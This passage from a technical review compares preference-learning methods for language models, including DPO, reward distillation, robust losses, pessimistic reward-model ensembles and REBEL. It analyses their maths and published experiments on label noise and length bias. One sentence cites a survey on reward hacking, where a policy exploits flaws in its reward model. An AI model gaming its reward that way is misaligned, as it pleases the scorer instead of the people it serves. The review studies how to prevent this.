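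Two features of the method can make a slightly wrong teacher harmful. In each round, the policy generates 8 responses to a prompt and the teacher picks the best and worst, which selects the pairs where its errors are most extreme. DPO then trains on these pairs with hard labels, so a reward gap of 0.05 in the wrong direction has the same effect as a gap of 5, whereas d-DPO would barely change the policy for the smaller gap. Zhang and colleagues also blame the hard labels. Because the data contained so little signal, the direction of the teacher's errors may also have been due to chance, and a teacher trained on different label flips might have done less damage.

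### Annotator confidence and the DRDO experiments

Nath and colleagues studied near-ties, without flipping any labels, in their experiments on DRDO, which trains a separate reward head to match the teacher and uses its own loss for preferences. They created an easy and a hard training set of about 10,000 pairs each from the Reddit summary comparisons described earlier, which have nine-point confidence ratings. The easy set combined above-median confidence with above-median edit distance, a measure of how much two texts differ. The hard set combined low confidence with low edit distance. Mean confidence was 7.3 in the easy set and 2.7 in the hard one.

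They trained a small Phi-3 model with each of DRDO, DPO and e-DPO on each set and on the full data of about 45,000 pairs. e-DPO is a form of distilled DPO that uses several reward models, in this case three. The trained models then summarised 1,000 news articles, a kind of text absent from the preference training. GPT-4o chose between the summaries, using a human-written summary as a reference.

| Training data | DRDO's win rate against DPO | DRDO's win rate against e-DPO |
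|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Easy pairs | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| Hard pairs | 79.8% | 79.0% |

If DRDO were especially resistant to near-ties, its lead should be larger on the hard pairs. It is 0.7 points larger against DPO and 1.9 points smaller against e-DPO, and sampling error could easily account for either difference. The results show that DRDO has a general advantage over both methods on this task, regardless of label quality. Both policies in each comparison learned from the same set, so the win rates can't measure how much the hard pairs harmed either one.

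The hard set isn't a clean test of near-ties. An annotator may report low confidence because they only slightly preferred one summary, which doesn't mean a group would split evenly. Low edit distance is also a confound, because DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses when they are similar. A method could do well on the hard set by avoiding this drop in probability, without handling weak preferences any better.

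The size of DRDO's lead depends heavily on how the judge makes the comparison. When GPT-4o compared each policy's summaries directly with the human ones, the human summaries won 52.8% of the time against DRDO, 54.4% against e-DPO and 58.5% against DPO. DRDO is still the best of the three, but under a Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that it would beat DPO about 56% of the time, not 80%. Some of the difference may be because the human summary was a reference in one test and a competitor in the other.

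Nath and colleagues also trained models on UltraFeedback and compared their responses to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. GPT-4 Turbo, an independent judge, chose DRDO's response over DPO's 61.6% of the time and over e-DPO's 62.0% of the time. This check is useful, but it didn't vary the quality of the labels.

In a second UltraFeedback test, which used DRDO's own teacher as the judge, DRDO had larger leads. The three largest policies, with 1.3 billion parameters or more, won 72% to 76% of comparisons on average against the supervised baseline, DPO and e-DPO. Results for the two smaller policies were mixed. DRDO's training includes predicting the teacher's scores, so a policy can learn the teacher's mistaken preferences and then score higher for them in the evaluation. The test can therefore show that the policy has learned to produce responses the teacher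 scores highly, but not that people would prefer those responses.

The last experiment compared full DRDO with versions missing part of its loss, using 40 news articles. Full DRDO won 85% of comparisons against the version without reward distillation and 90% against the version without the preference term. The paper concludes that distillation contributes slightly more, but these win rates suggest that the preference term does, although the difference is only two articles.

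Full DRDO beat IPO, which has no teacher, on 26 of the 40 articles. GPT-4o also rated the summaries from 0 to 1, and both methods averaged 0.21. The sample is too small to say whether DRDO is better than IPO here.

### Robust losses without a teacher

A different approach is to choose a loss that flips can't distort on average. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which the loss at m and the loss at −m always add up to the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−m), with K = 1. If L is a symmetric loss and labels flip at rate ε, the average loss is

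(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) = (1 − 2ε)L(m) + εK

Random label flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best policy is the same as with clean labels. Unlike rDPO, the method doesn't require the flip rate ε.

The sigmoid loss also pushes less on pairs where the policy's ranking is strongly opposed to the label. At m = −5, the push is 0.007, compared with 0.99 for DPO. If most of the data has taught the policy to prefer one kind of answer, a flipped label that contradicts the rest has little influence. But a correct label has just as little influence when the policy is badly wrong.

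Symmetric losses are much less suitable for near-ties. The formula above also holds when the minority labels are honest judgments instead of flips, so they don't change the optimum either. If 51% of people prefer one answer, the sigmoid loss is minimized at an infinite margin, even with unlimited labels. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that such losses preserve the ranking of responses but not the size of the rewards, which reward distillation is meant to preserve.

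They tested the idea with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy's response was more helpful than a reference response. ROPO normally combines a robust loss with filtering and resampling the data, but they used only its loss, which is a weighted mix of DPO's logistic loss and the sigmoid loss. The table gives win rates as percentages.

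| Method | Anthropic, ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | UltraFeedback, ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 55.4 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 61.0 | 58.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO on both datasets even when no labels are flipped (ε = 0), and its lead grows with the flip rate, from 3.0 to 5.2 points on UltraFeedback. This growth suggests that the loss resists label errors as well as performing better in general. The original datasets also contain label errors, which may account for some of the lead at ε = 0.

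In this test rDPO did no better than DPO, although Nishimori and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. Zhang and colleagues found that rDPO beat DPO by 6 points at ε = 0.3. On Anthropic data, flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's score by 14 points in one experiment and 3 in the other. The experiments used different models, judges, values of β and numbers of pairs, and either result could be a poor guide to a new setting.

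This disagreement also rules out an indirect comparison between robust losses and reward distillation. Nishimori and colleagues didn't test a distillation method, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test ROPO or a symmetric loss. Both experiments include DPO and rDPO, but the relative performance of these two methods changes too much between experiments to use them as shared baselines. A direct comparison would need to test d-DPO, DP3O and the sigmoid loss on the same flipped data, preferably with some genuine near-ties.

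Robust losses can also protect the teacher from label errors. Nishimori and colleagues trained small reward models to identify the larger of two handwritten digits, using 10,000 pairs and 100 passes over the data. With the usual logistic loss, test accuracy fell from 89.8% on clean labels to 66.2% at ε = 0.3. With the sigmoid loss, it fell from 91.2% to 80.9%. Flipped labels can evidently harm a separate reward model, particularly if it trains long enough to memorise them. But a teacher trained with the sigmoid loss would be a poor choice for distillation, because its reward differences would be the wrong size even though it ranked responses correctly.

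The loss that Wang and colleagues propose avoids this problem, at least in theory. It is

−log [(eᵐ + a) / (eᵐ + 1)], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative log probability of the recorded label, allowing for flips. For a policy, m is the implicit gap, and for a reward model it is the difference between two scores. With unlimited labels and the right ε, the best gap for the mild pair is 0.5, as with rDPO. Unlike rDPO's loss, this one has a lower bound, and the loss on a label that completely contradicts the model is at most 0.85 at ε = 0.3. A teacher trained with this loss could supply corrected gaps for distillation, so the two approaches are compatible.

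Wang and colleagues also prove that overestimating ε does no harm, but their proof relies on the assumption that every true preference is certain. If the flip rate is 0.3 and ε is set to 0.4 in the loss, a pair whose true preference is certain still has its optimum at an infinite gap, which is correct. But the overestimate harms near-ties. The mild pair's best gap becomes 1.07 instead of 0.5, the same error that rDPO makes.

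### Removing suspect labels

Developers can also use a reward model to find labels that look wrong and then drop or reverse them, instead of changing the loss. How well this works depends on the strength of the preference. At ε = 0.3, about 30% of labels on the confident pair favour the weaker answer, and 98% of those are flips. On the mild pair, 45% of labels favour the weaker answer, but only 41% of those are flips and the rest are honest choices.

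If a filter removes every label that contradicts the teacher, all the remaining labels on the mild pair favor the same answer. DPO's optimal margin for that pair is then infinite, even though the true preference was 62%. Filtering only where the teacher is confident avoids most of this problem, but leaves the flipped labels on mild pairs. Distillation doesn't require identifying the wrong labels, because it replaces every label with the teacher's reward gap.

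Developers can also drop near-ties from the training data. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they excluded the comparisons with the weakest stated preferences. This prevents DPO from treating a nearly random label as a certain preference. But it also removes the information that the two answers are about equally good, and training on other pairs can change the policy's odds between them. Distillation with a target reward difference of zero would keep those odds near the reference model's.

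All of these methods become less reliable if the flip rate varies between pairs. Nishimori and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis and expect more errors when two responses are similar. A single ε would then be too high for clear pairs and too low for close ones. A teacher doesn't need ε, but it would still shrink the gaps on close pairs more than the others. It would also be impossible to tell from its scores whether a small gap came from flips or from real indifference.

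## Systematic bias in the labels and training against several reward models

A systematic bias in the labels can reverse the sign of a reward gap, whereas random flips at a rate below one half only shrink the gap. In the running example, the better answer leads by a reward gap of 0.5. Suppose it is also the longer answer, and hurried annotators in effect add 1 point to the reward of short answers. They choose as though the gap were −0.5, so only 38% of the labels favour the better answer. Collecting more labels makes the mistake more certain, and with 100 labels from similar pairs, the majority favours the weaker kind of answer about 99% of the time.

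A teacher fitted to unlimited labels of this kind learns a gap of −0.5. If the reference model makes the two answers equally likely, distillation at β = 0.1 then makes the weaker one 148 times as likely as the better one. DPO with many labels per pair gives the same result.

Pooling similar pairs protects a reward model from random errors, which have no pattern that repeats across pairs, but not from a bias that does repeat, such as a preference for short answers. Accuracy on held-out pairs won't reveal such a bias if the same annotators labelled them. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a dataset in which the preferred answer is the longer one in 58% of pairs, so a model can raise its measured accuracy by using length as a shortcut.

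### Maximising the worst-case advantage

Fisch and colleagues propose training against a set of plausible reward models, S, instead of trusting a single one. The policy should maximise

min over r in S of [average r under π − average r under π_ref] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The difference in brackets is the policy's advantage, or how much higher its responses score on average than the reference model's. Subtracting the reference model's average makes the reward models comparable, because any constant added to all of one model's scores cancels out. The minimum then selects the reward model under which the policy improves least. This approach, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning.

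Suppose that the reference model makes two answers equally likely, β = 1, and the set contains two reward models, one with a gap of 0.5 and one with a gap of 2. The best policy for the gap of 2 produces the first answer 88% of the time. If the gap of 0.5 is correct, that policy's objective is −0.14, which is worse than leaving the reference model unchanged. The best policy for the gap of 0.5 produces the first answer 62% of the time, and its objective is 0.03 under a gap of 0.5 and 0.21 under a gap of 2. Pessimistic training therefore selects the 62% policy, because its worst-case objective is higher.

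Theorem 2 in the paper generalises this choice. Under the theorem, the best pessimistic policy is the optimal policy for one of the reward models in the set, the one whose optimal policy π_r has the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference model, KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). This divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the usual RLHF penalty averages over the policy's, so it is large when the policy rarely produces text that the reference model often produces.

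The proof has three steps:

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that we find the best policy for each reward model before looking for the worst reward model.
2. Write each reward as β log(π_r / π_ref) + β log Z(x), as in the derivation of DPO. The Z(x) terms cancel in the advantage, which becomes β × KL(π_r ‖ π_ref) + β × KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).
3. Subtract the RLHF penalty, β × KL(π_r ‖ π_ref). Only β × KL(π_ref ‖ π_r) remains, and the worst reward model is the one that makes it smallest.

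The swap in step 1 generally requires a convex set, one that contains every weighted average of its members. The theorem also allows a finite list of reward models, for which it can fail. If the cautious model's gap in the example were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the two models would disagree about which answer is better. The theorem would then select the policy for −0.5, which produces the first answer 38% of the time. That policy's objective is −0.28 if the other model is right, while the reference model's is 0 under both reward models, so the reference model is the best pessimistic policy. Adding the weighted averages to the list would repair the theorem, because they include a gap of 0. This matters for biased labels because reward models with different biases are likely to disagree about some answers.

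### The loss used in practice

Instead of solving the constrained problem exactly, Fisch and colleagues minimise

min over r in S of [average of (g_r − βΔ)²] + γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

where g_r is reward model r's gap for a pair and γ sets the strength of the new penalty. They choose the minimum separately for each small batch of training pairs. They estimate the KL term on responses sampled from the reference model, which worked slightly better in early runs than using the responses in the preference data.

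Training towards whichever teacher the policy already matches best is pessimistic in that it initially favours the smallest change. At the start of training, Δ is zero, so the loss for each teacher is its average squared gap, and the minimum selects the teacher with the smallest gaps on that batch. With gaps of 0.5 and 2, the losses are 0.25 and 4, and training moves Δ towards 0.5. With gaps of −0.5 and 2, it moves Δ towards −0.5, and only the KL penalty limits this change. The practical loss therefore has the same weakness as the theorem when teachers disagree about which answer is better.

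The set S needs to be the smallest set that contains a good approximation to what people want. If it is too small, every member may be wrong in the same way. Nearly any change will score badly under some member of a set that is too large, so the policy will stay close to the reference model. For instance, a set containing every gap from −2 to 2 leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged.

The KL penalty also implicitly enlarges the set of reward models. Fisch and colleagues prove that using it is equivalent to adding all reward models whose gaps are within some average squared distance of a member's gaps, so even a single teacher represents a range of similar ones. The paper combines these ideas in four methods.

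| Method | Teachers | Main loss | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DPO (d-DPO) | one | squared distillation loss | no |
| Pessimistic DPO (p-DPO) | none | DPO loss | yes |
| Pessimistic distilled DPO (dp-DPO) | one | squared distillation loss | yes |
| Pessimistic ensemble DPO (e-DPO) | several | smallest squared distillation loss in the set | yes |

For p-DPO, the implicit set contains every reward function whose DPO loss is close to the minimum. On a pair with one label, a gap of 4.6 already lowers the loss to 0.01. An infinite gap is hardly better, so the penalty favours the finite one. In a simplified analysis of a single pair, p-DPO's best implicit gap is log(β/γ − 1). If γ is a tenth of β, this gap is 2.2 for every pair, which is also the target of conservative DPO when it assumes that 90% of labels are correct. In a three-response example, Fisch and colleagues found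 that adding the implied third comparison barely changed p-DPO's solution but compressed IPO's. However, a constant target favours the recorded winner on every pair, so p-DPO has no obvious protection against a consistent preference for short answers in the labels.

### The summarisation experiment

To test these methods, Fisch and colleagues used the Reddit summary comparisons (the TL;DR dataset) and PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. They first trained an oracle, a reward model that stood in for true human preferences, and relabelled all the pairs with it. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means at least 10% more tokens.

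They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20%, 30%, and so on up to 80% of the time. For e-DPO, they drew five subsets from each training set, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, and trained one reward model on each. These five teachers should differ in how much they reward length. The other distillation methods used one teacher, trained on the whole set. They measured success by how much higher the oracle scored a policy's summaries than those of the supervised model from which training began.

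All the methods improved on the supervised model at every level of bias, but their order changed:

- When the longer summary won in at most half the pairs, d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all beat DPO and IPO, with p < 0.01. e-DPO was generally the best.
- When it won in more than 60% of pairs, d-DPO scored highest and again beat DPO and IPO significantly.
- p-DPO brought no benefit over the distillation methods, which suggests that matching a teacher's reward gaps mattered more than the KL penalty.

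The sets that favoured short summaries were the difficult ones because the oracle tends to prefer longer ones. A set in which the longer summary wins 60% of the time is almost unbiased by the oracle's standard. At 80%, the data exaggerate the oracle's existing preference, so a policy that overvalues length may be penalised only slightly in the evaluation.

Fisch and colleagues also tracked which teacher the e-DPO policy matched best on each training pair. When the training data favoured short summaries, the best match was usually a teacher trained on pairs that favoured long ones, and vice versa. They conclude that the ensemble helps because it includes teachers that don't share the training set's bias.

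The minimum in the loss could explain this pattern. Suppose that a short summary is better by 1 point on quality, and that one teacher adds 0.5 for brevity while another subtracts 0.5. Their gaps are 1.5 and 0.5, so at the start of training the minimum selects the second teacher, which favours length. If most winners in the dataset are short, this happens on most pairs. If most winners are long, the minimum usually selects teachers that favour brevity. The oracle doesn't favour brevity, which may be why e-DPO loses its lead above 60%. The method can thus correct for the direction of a bias that isn't specified in advance, as long as the teachers differ on the biased feature.

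The experiment also poses an easier problem than biased annotators would, because every label agrees with the oracle and only the selection of pairs is skewed. In the set where the longer summary wins 20% of the time, it correctly wins in about 6,000 pairs, enough to build a subset of up to 7,500 pairs in which the longer summary wins 80% of the time. If annotators had wrongly rejected good long summaries, many of those 6,000 pairs would be missing or reversed, and resampling couldn't restore them.

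The error bars reflect uncertainty from the finite number of test summaries, but not variation between training runs. Pilot runs suggested that the random seed had little effect, though Fisch and colleagues didn't check this for every method because of the compute required. They also used validation data to tune β separately for each level of bias. If the oracle also scored those validation runs, the results show how well each method performs with a good β, which would be harder to choose for developers who have only biased labels.

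### When developers know the bias

Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the biased feature when they built their ensemble. They could also have used that knowledge to train a single teacher on the balanced subset, in which the longer summary wins half the time. They didn't compare the ensemble with such a teacher, so the experiment can't show that five teachers are better than one trained on balanced data.

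*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses reward gaps to decide which pairs to keep for training. Because length bias in a reward model would carry over into these gaps, the paper tries to reduce it by training the reward models on samples balanced by length. It also adds a term proportional to response length to discourage the models from scoring responses higher for being longer.

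Correcting a reward model's bias is only useful if the policy learns from the corrected scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) tests this with ArmoRM, a reward model trained to counteract length bias. REBEL, which matches reward differences with a squared loss, and QRPO, the paper's own regression method, used the scores directly, while DPO and SimPO used preference labels made from the same scores. The paper compares how much the policies' implicit rewards rose with response length, using the best Llama model for each method on one dataset. REBEL and QRPO showed much less length bias than DPO and SimPO, even though SimPO's responses were shorter on average than DPO's.

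These results support distillation when the teacher is good. The paper suggests that turning the scores into labels may reintroduce the length bias. It also notes that if the reward itself correlates strongly with length, the optimal policy will have the same bias.

A crude correction may not be enough even for a known bias. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports a test that subtracted a multiple of each response's length from its reward before labelling the pairs. The penalty that shortened responses most in the first round reduced length only to a limited extent over four rounds, and performance fell. A version of DPO with a length penalty in its loss cut the average length from 1,709 to 1,613, or about 6%. Both corrections relied on labels, so neither shows how a policy would respond if trained to match length-corrected reward gaps.

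### Unknown biases and the cost of ensembles

It is hard to build reward models that differ on a biased feature without knowing which feature is biased. Fisch and colleagues tried an ensemble that didn't require this knowledge, made of checkpoints from one reward model's training run, and saw no gain. These checkpoints learn from the same preference pairs, so they probably share most of their errors.

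If every teacher has the same bias, even the smallest gap in the set is wrong. In the opening example, the true gap was 0.5 in favour of the longer answer. If five teachers give the shorter answer bonuses between 0.8 and 1.2, their gaps run from −0.3 to −0.7. The practical loss starts by moving towards −0.3, which limits the damage but still favours the weaker answer. The teachers' agreement would also make the wrong ranking look reliable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that ensembles are generally more robust than single models but can't eliminate reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward model. This is especially true when the ensemble's members make similar errors.

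The same limit applies to ensembles without separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses several policies, each supplying an implicit reward. The method subtracts an average from each policy's rewards to make them comparable, then takes the lowest reward for each response. This can reduce the effect of one policy overrating a response by chance. But if all the policies learn from parts of one dataset, a bias throughout that dataset will affect them all.

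Nath and colleagues object that e-DPO needs a carefully constructed set of reward models, which limits its practical use, and they designed DRDO to work with a single teacher. Training several teachers takes only moderately more computing. At the training speeds that Fisch and colleagues report, one reward model took about 133 chip-hours and one policy about 889, so going from one teacher to five raises the total by about half, not counting scoring responses or estimating the KL penalty. Developers can also reuse the teachers while tuning the policy. The need to choose teachers with usefully different errors is a harder objection to answer. Using a single teacher avoids that work but gives up the protection that several teachers provide.

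### Robustness to changed preferences

A policy can also fail because the people who use it want something different from the people who labelled its training data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, address this by changing the weight of the training pairs instead of the set of teachers. They start from REBEL and minimise the worst average loss over all data distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. A distribution here covers prompts, pairs of responses and their reward differences. They use three measures of distance, each with its own approximate algorithm:

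- The Wasserstein distance measures how far data points would have to move. The algorithm adds a penalty on losses that would change quickly if the data changed slightly.
- With the KL divergence, pairs with larger losses get exponentially more weight. At a temperature of 1, a pair with a loss of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as a pair with a loss of 0.
- With the χ² divergence, which measures the average squared change in the weights, only pairs whose loss exceeds a threshold count, in proportion to the excess.

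None of these methods removes a teacher's bias. Sahu and Wells assume that errors in the reward differences average to zero, which would be false if the teacher consistently favored short answers. The Wasserstein version could in principle handle a bias small enough to fit within the chosen distance, but the KL and χ² algorithms only reweight the teacher's gaps. At the start of a REBEL round, the loss on a pair is the squared gap. If the teacher wrongly assigns one pair a gap of 3 and correctly assigns another a gap of 0.5, the KL version at a temperature of 5 gives the wrong pair almost six times the weight. The minimum in e-DPO has the opposite effect, initially selecting the teacher with the smallest gaps.

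In theory, with d features and n samples per round, the squared error in the policy's parameters shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n for the Wasserstein and KL versions of the method. Quadrupling the data therefore cuts the squared error to about a quarter, compared with about half under the guarantees from earlier analyses of robust DPO. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the policy has a similarly simple form, and that the sampled responses keep varying in every relevant direction. The error is the distance from the best robust policy, so the guarantee doesn't cover how good that policy is by people's actual standards. For the χ² version, Sahu and Wells prove only the slower rate and conjecture the faster one.

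The χ² version nevertheless did best in their experiments. In one, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that gave anger a weight of 0.1 and fear a weight of 0.9, then varied the weights across the whole range at test time. The rewards of DPO and ordinary REBEL fell steadily as the weights moved away from the training mixture, while those of χ² REBEL stayed high. In another, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of ArmoRM's objectives and tested it on five, three of which were not used in training. The robust versions of REBEL again did better on those three. These tests used only 64 and 128 prompts.

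A third experiment trained Llama models on general prompts with ArmoRM as the teacher and tested them on Anthropic's human preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which training raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

| Method | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 73.5 | 74.2 |
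| KL DPO | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| KL REBEL | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| χ² REBEL | 77.3 | 78.0 |

The robust versions improve on REBEL by about 2 to 3.5 points, with reported uncertainties of 1.1 to 1.5 points on each figure. Sahu and Wells call these percentages win rates, but they measure how often the log-ratio margin is positive on existing pairs. Nobody judged any text that the policies wrote, and a policy can achieve a positive margin while the probability of both responses falls.

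## Training on the policy's own fresh responses

A fixed dataset constrains the policy's odds only among the responses it contains. In the four-word example, distillation matched the gap between "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", but the probability of "sat sat sat", which was not in the dataset, rose to 62%. If the policy writes new responses during training, "sat sat sat" soon appears among them. A reward model can score it immediately, and if the score is low, the next update lowers its probability. Annotators could judge it too, but developers would have to pause training and pay for new labels in every round.

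### Coverage improves as the policy does

Gao and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy and its probability under the source of the training data. If the target policy gives some answer half the time and the data source gives it one time in 1,000, the measure is at least 500. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a milder measure, which compares the average squared error in the implicit rewards on the target policy's responses with the average on the dataset's. This measure can stay small even when the target policy gives responses missing from the data, provided that a model that is accurate on the dataset is also accurate on those responses.

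Sampling from the current policy improves coverage during training. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference model's responses is of the best kind. Two responses to each of 30,000 prompts then include about 60 of them. If the first round of training raises the share to one in 50, the same number of responses from the updated policy includes about 1,200.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels training on fresh responses saves. Let C be the coverage ratio, a the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, and R a limit on how large those parameters can be. In the worst case, learning offline from preference labels takes on the order of C/a² labels. On-policy DPO takes on the order of R²/a² or C × log(R/a), whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and a = 0.1, offline learning takes 100,000 labels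 and on-policy DPO takes about 3,900, ignoring constants. Both methods need roughly C labels to get started, because a policy can't learn about a response that never appears.

The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels, large batches and a policy with a simple mathematical form. The offline limit also applies to learning from labels, so it doesn't directly cover distillation from reward gaps. But Kim and colleagues saw the expected pattern for DPO on Reddit summaries, in averages over five runs. Five rounds on fresh responses gave clearly better results than five passes over the first round's responses, where passes after the first didn't help. Fresh samples may not fully explain why iterative methods do better, because those methods also use a separate reward model, which Zhang and colleagues found matters too.

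### REBEL, one round at a time

REBEL turns reward distillation into a loop. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy, π_t.
2. Score both with the reward model and take the difference, g.
3. Train the policy to minimise the average of (g − βΔ_t)², where Δ_t is the log-ratio margin measured from π_t instead of from the reference model.

The trained policy then becomes the current policy for the next round. For instance, with g = 0.5 and β = 1, a policy that writes the first response twice as often as the second is trained to raise those odds from 2:1 to about 3.3:1.

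One of the two responses should come from the current policy, so that the regression is accurate on the text the policy writes. The other may come from another source, such as a fixed dataset.

Gao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, at least one of the policies from T rounds comes close to the average reward of any competing policy that the data cover. Its shortfall is at most on the order of

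√(1/T) + √(C × regression error)

where the regression error is the average squared loss on sampled responses and C is the coverage ratio for the competitor. More rounds shrink the first term. The second reflects the risk that a policy which fits the sampled responses is wrong about the competitor's. With C = 500 and an error of 0.01, this term is already 2.2, several times the gap in the running example, so the guarantee only says much when coverage is good or the fit is very close. It also concerns the reward model's scores, whatever people think of the responses.

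REBEL can also handle preferences that no set of scores can express, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In this version, the policy writes a third response, a preference model estimates how often each of the other two would be preferred to it, and the difference between the two estimates replaces the reward gap. This version has a stricter coverage condition, because the data must cover every possible competing policy instead of just one.

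### Summaries and chat

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia models, using a reward model of the same size as each policy. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones on 600 test posts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won, averaged over three training runs, except for PPO's figure for the largest model, which comes from an earlier paper.

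| Method | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO, offline | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | not reported |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

The comparison between REBEL and iterative DPO is the most informative for reward distillation. Both methods sampled fresh pairs, used the same reward model and updated from the previous policy, but iterative DPO kept only which response scored higher. REBEL's win rate was 7 to 8 points higher. Some of that gap may come from the difference in penalty, because β was 0.05 for iterative DPO and 1 for REBEL.

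REBEL's lead over PPO is smaller and depends on tuning the step size η, which equals 1/β. In the 2.8-billion-parameter runs, REBEL won 70.2% of comparisons with η = 1, but its win rate fell below PPO's, to between 55.5% and 62.5%, with η at 0.3, 0.7 or 2. REBEL's practical advantages are clearer, since it has no value network to train and used less time and memory than PPO.

In the same runs, offline DPO's summaries had a reward score of 2.40, between PPO's 2.37 and REBEL's 2.44, but GPT-4 judged them much worse. DPO's KL divergence from the supervised model was 64.3, compared with 27.2 for PPO and 29.0 for REBEL. The reward model may overrate text that differs so much from its training data.

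Gao and colleagues also plotted reward against KL divergence during training for PPO and REBEL. REBEL diverged further and reached higher scores, but towards the end the two methods had similar scores and divergence. When they sorted the summaries from one final policy per method by divergence, REBEL scored higher where divergence was small but needed more divergence to reach its highest scores. I don't think this shows a clearly better trade-off between reward and divergence over the whole range.

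The chat experiments had no PPO baseline. The first used REBEL to train OpenChat-3.5 with the same reward model as APA, an earlier reinforcement learning method. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that GPT-4 grades, REBEL scored 8.06 and APA scored 7.43. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, REBEL won 17.3% of comparisons and APA won 14.7% after an adjustment for length. Without the adjustment, APA won 14.2% and REBEL won 12.8%.

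Gao and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ArmoRM as the teacher. The policy generated five responses to each prompt, and training used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. DPO and the first round of REBEL used the same pairs, which allows a direct comparison of hard labels with reward gaps. REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.3%, against 44.9% for DPO. The two were almost level on AlpacaEval without the adjustment (41.8% and 41.6%) and on the harder Arena-Hard prompts (34.5 and 34.0). A second round of REBEL raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval figure to 48.5% but lowered Arena-Hard to 30.4. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting.

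That first round probably didn't match reward gaps. With β at 10⁻⁶, even a gap of 0.01 sets a target log-ratio margin of 10,000, which no ordinary training run would approach. The derivative of the squared loss, −2(g − βΔ_t), therefore stays close to −2g. Training keeps pushing each pair in proportion to its gap and never reaches a stopping point, so the gaps act as weights instead of targets. They still carry more information than hard labels, but they don't provide the finite target that distinguishes distillation in theory.

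Hasanaliyev and colleagues report that REBEL reached twice DPO's reward margin when they ran it offline on Anthropic's dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A wider margin isn't evidence of better responses, particularly for REBEL, which is appealing because it can stop widening the margin.

### The squared loss as ordinary reinforcement learning

REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, samples a response and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on that response. RLOO, the leave-one-out version, uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, RLOO weights them by 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33.

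Sun and colleagues show that the leave-one-out squared loss described earlier has the same gradient when the responses are fresh. Write Rᵢ for response i's score minus β log(π/π_ref), which is its reward after the KL penalty. The loss compares implicit rewards with scores, so response i's mismatch is exactly −Rᵢ. Taking half the sum of squares over K responses and differentiating gives

−β × K/(K − 1) × sum over i of (Rᵢ − average of the other R's) × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

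Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it raises each response's log-probability in proportion to how far its Rᵢ exceeds the average R of the other responses. This is RLOO's update, up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. With two responses, each one's R is the baseline for the other.

The equivalence holds for a single step. After that, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and the two methods' updates differ. Plain RLOO samples new responses, while the squared loss can reuse the batch because its target limits how far each margin grows. In the summarisation runs, REBEL made four passes over each batch. At 6.9 billion parameters, it won 78.1% of comparisons, against 74.2% for RLOO with two responses per prompt and 77.9% with four, though the RLOO figures come from another team's experiments.

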